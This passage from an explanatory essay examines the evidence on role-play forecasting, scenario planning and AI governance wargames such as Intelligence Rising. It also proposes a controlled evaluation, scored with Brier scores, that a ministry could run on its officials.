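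The 2005 comparison leaves out one of the original conflicts, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products with nobody representing consumers. Green had a fair reason for excluding it, since the method is meant for conflicts in which the parties interact. But it was the only conflict in which the game theorists did better than the role-players, by 84 per cent to 76. Including it raises the game theorists' average to 37 per cent and the role-players' to 63, so the gap narrows but remains large.

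Interacting with other people seems to matter more than imagining oneself in a role. Avin and colleagues, who cite this research in support of AI games, point to a later experiment in which experts and novices forecast badly when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. It is very hard for one person to predict how several people with different aims will respond to one another. Experts on conflict who used no formal method forecast correctly only about one time in three.

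A single role-play is still wrong more than a third of the time. When Green combined the results of all the groups that had played each conflict, the combined forecast was right in seven cases out of eight. The ministry could likewise combine the results of ten short games about one decision. In his 2002 paper, Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts would take about 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to write the description, assuming students play the parts.

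### Objections, and the problem of precedent

Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and only 21 sent forecasts. Most of those who refused said they were too busy, but several thought game theory didn't apply to these problems. The participants were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Five economics students later rated how far the game theorists' explanations applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. The study therefore compares role-play with what willing game theorists do in under an hour, as Green says he intended. It doesn't test what a careful formal model could achieve.

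Armstrong (2002) argues in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that the biases in the design favoured the game theorists, so role-play's true advantage is probably larger. He may be right, but he was not disinterested, since the role-play results for four of the first six conflicts came from his own earlier research. The result would be more convincing if researchers with no attachment to the method replicated it.

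A more serious difficulty for AI is that the list of possible decisions always included the correct one. Nobody can write a complete list of what governments might do when a company builds a system that outperforms its own researchers. Students also have some idea of how an angry nurse or a stubborn manager bargains, but no one has led a country through the arrival of radically transformative AI, so players have to invent the role as well as the decision. The role-players did worst on the artists' protest, where the government surprisingly gave in.

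Players in most AI games also make a long chain of decisions. If a role-play predicts each of five successive decisions correctly 62 per cent of the time, independently, it predicts the whole sequence correctly only about 9 per cent of the time (0.62⁵). Green's players only negotiated, whereas AI games add dice, technology trees and facilitators' rulings, so the rules partly determine the result. Green's figures therefore can't be used to estimate the accuracy of *Intelligence Rising* or the AI Futures exercise.

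The findings should apply better to narrow questions about familiar behaviour. A standoff between a company's lawyers and inspectors who arrive without a warrant is not very different from a pay dispute. The ministry therefore has much better grounds for trusting role-plays about how the lawyers would respond than role-plays about whether two nuclear powers would fight over superintelligence.

### Experiments on scenario planning

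Researchers who study scenario planning can rarely wait ten years to see who was right, so most experiments measure confidence, bias or choices. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that working through several scenarios tended to widen the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities. Wider ranges usually count as an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. But if an official widens her estimate of how long recruitment will take from "6 to 12 months" to "2 to 40 months", the estimate is harder to prove wrong, and she may not have learned anything. To find out whether the wider ranges are better, researchers have to compare a series of such estimates with what happened.

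Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning improved people's decisions and made them less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested experts instead of students, using long-range investment decisions in the experts' own field, and the results were less favourable. Seeing several scenarios didn't consistently raise or lower the experts' confidence. Their opinion of an investment depended on how it fared in the scenario they had just considered, though they also came to prefer more flexible options.

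That last study should worry anyone who chooses scenarios for other people. If experts' judgements depend on the scenario they are shown, choosing four stories from the ministry's 22 configurations may determine which option looks best. The preference for flexibility is more encouraging, since flexibility suits a ministry that can't tell which future is coming.

Goodwin and Wright describe another experiment, which bears on who should take part. Participants first learned to see a decision problem from one of two perspectives and then discussed it in groups. The framing influenced groups whose members all shared a perspective more than it influenced mixed groups. The experiment measured people's choices, which are stronger evidence than their opinions of the discussion.

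There is much less evidence about whole organisations. In a 2010 review, Goodwin and Wright found only one study of whether companies that used scenario planning performed better. It had replies from just 22 water companies and 25 IT consultancies, which Goodwin and Wright thought too few for even a tentative conclusion. One of the two reviewers had run a scenario exercise for the mortgage business of a large European bank months before the American subprime crisis. The directors showed no awareness of anything that might cause such a crisis, and the bank was considering lending more to subprime borrowers. Goodwin and Wright say they don't know whether inviting outsiders with contrary views would have helped.

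More experiments may follow. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) argue for them in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, using scenario planning as the example. In a reply to commentators, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) mention three controlled experiments of their own, the results of which are to appear separately.

### Why detail makes a story too convincing

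The ministry's story about stolen weights has roughly five steps, from the promise of limits through the contractor's theft to the two states' suspicion of each other. Suppose each step has a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it. The chance that all five occur is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

A reader who finds every step likely will probably find the story likely too, although it fails to happen five times out of six. Goodwin and Wright describe this as anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single event and adjust too little. In their example, a machine has 100 parts, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, and the chance that all of them work is about one in 38,000.

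Adding detail can even make a story seem more probable, though it can never make the story more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations would be suspended in every future where both events happened. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

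Scenario writers depend on this effect. A manager who has never taken an oil shortage seriously may do so after reading a believable account of one. Schoemaker saw the method as using one bias to counteract another, people's overconfidence in the future they already expect. That works only if all the scenarios are equally vivid. If a ministry has one gripping story about an AI race and three dull ones about other futures, the race will probably seem the most likely whatever the evidence.

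Multiplying probabilities can also make a danger seem less likely than it is. Someone who wants to dismiss a danger can divide it into ten steps, give each a modest probability and claim that the combined probability is negligible. This ignores other routes to the same result. A hacker or a foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, or a careless employee might leak them, so a copy in unknown hands is more likely than the contractor story. Planners should estimate the chance of the condition that matters to their plan, and treat the scenario's plot as one way it could come about.

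### What people say the AI games changed

Nearly all the evidence on whether AI exercises change judgement comes from participants' own accounts. Avin and colleagues report that most players of the early, unstructured games wanted to play again and many wanted to read more. Those are good signs for an educational game, but players could also enjoy a game that gave them a mistaken picture of the world.

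The three facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* describe larger changes in their own thinking. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games made the facilitators much more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept that China might "win" if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to respect how much can depend on arbitrary events. They also concluded that information and lobbying are not enough to change how companies and governments behave without a change in incentives. They alternate between optimism and pessimism about the outcome.

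The games can't explain all the changes of view described in these reflections. The facilitators ran them between 2020 and 2024, when ChatGPT appeared and AI progress surprised many people who hadn't played them. All three facilitators also worked on AI professionally. They reconstructed their earlier views afterwards, and nobody had recorded probabilities at the start. Their greater fear of war is especially hard to interpret, because war or something close to it was a common ending in a game they had designed.

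Gruetzemacher and colleagues also believe that players changed. They report that people became able to discuss transformative AI without embarrassment, and that many players came away with more humility about planning and more interest in cybersecurity and computing power. But players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The researchers describe all this only as "facilitator impressions". In 2024 they wrote that a more rigorous evaluation by Lara Mani and colleagues, based on surveys and interviews with players, was forthcoming.

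There is no reason to doubt Adler's title, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. But dice determined the values of Adler's AI character, and with kinder values the same exercise might have been reassuring.

Self-reports have other weaknesses. People tend to see an event as inevitable once it has happened, so they misremember how surprised they were. Goodwin and Wright cite a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts were skilled at explaining away their failed forecasts, for example by saying they had been almost right or that only the timing was off. Playing a role can also bias the player. Green's 2002 paper describes an experiment in which people read identical material about a legal dispute after learning which side they would represent, and the two sides gave different estimates of a fair judgment. Someone who has spent four hours defending a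 developer's interests may leave with a more favourable view of developers and sincerely report the change as insight.

### An evaluation the ministry could run

A modest trial would avoid most of these problems. The ministry could randomly choose 20 of 40 officials to play the stolen-weights game. The other 20 would spend the same time reading and discussing a written briefing with the same facts. Without this second group, the ministry couldn't tell what the role-play added beyond the facts. The second group can play six months later, so nobody misses out.

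| When | What all 40 officials do | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| A week before | Give probabilities for 30 events, list what could make the inspectorate fail, and divide its emergency budget | Seals the answers |
| The same afternoon, after the game or briefing | Repeat all three tasks and decide what to do in a new case | Has outside judges rate the decisions without knowing who played |
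| Six months later | Repeat the tasks without seeing their earlier answers | Checks which budgets, procedures and working contacts have changed |
| As events happen | Nothing | Scores the forecasts |

The forecasts need clear questions with dates, such as "Will a leading developer confirm by 30 June that an outsider has copied its best model?" The ministry's signposts are a good source of questions, since officials already have to watch them. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a similar combination, in which planners write several scenarios and forecasters put probabilities on possible events. The evaluator should separately score any event the ministry can bring about itself.

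The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which is the average over all the questions of the squared error already used for the ministry's published forecast of a race. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the players' average improves from 0.24 before the game to 0.20 afterwards, but the readers improve by the same amount, the scores don't show that playing the game helped more than reading.

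Luck makes small improvements hard to detect. If each event really has a 70 per cent chance, officials who move from 60 to 70 per cent improve their expected score by only 0.01. Three times in ten the event won't happen, and the 60 per cent forecast will score better. The ministry would need roughly 340 independent questions for this gain to be twice its standard error, a common test for telling a real effect from chance. An improvement from 40 to 70 per cent would need only about 40 questions. Adding officials doesn't solve the problem, because they are all forecasting the same events. With 30 questions, the ministry can therefore detect only a very large gain or loss in accuracy. To detect smaller changes, it would have to pool results from many exercises with different questions.

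The lists may be more informative. The evaluator can count the dangers each official names, leaving out those that appeared in the game or the briefing, and then count the different dangers named by the whole group. The two numbers can move in opposite directions. If the 20 players name four dangers each before the game and six afterwards, but their combined list shrinks from 30 to 18, each official is aware of more dangers but the ministry as a whole is aware of fewer.

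To test decisions, the evaluator should use a new case that differs from the game. Officials who have just played through a theft will naturally handle another theft well, so the evaluator might ask about a developer that hides a serious accident. What the officials do six months later is better evidence. If they say they now take emergency powers seriously but nobody has drafted the entry order, the exercise has changed their attitudes without making the ministry better prepared. To measure agreement, the evaluator can compare the budgets that officials proposed privately. A smaller spread means more agreement, which is welcome only if the judges also think the budgets have improved.

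Several smaller games are better than one large one, because the evaluator can then compare groups whose games ended differently. If players whose game ended in war raise their estimates of war, and players whose game ended in a treaty lower theirs, many of them were probably influenced by chance events in their own game. The ministry should also decide beforehand what result would lead it to stop running games. If the readers do as well as the players on forecasts, lists, decisions and working contacts, it can send out only the briefing next year.
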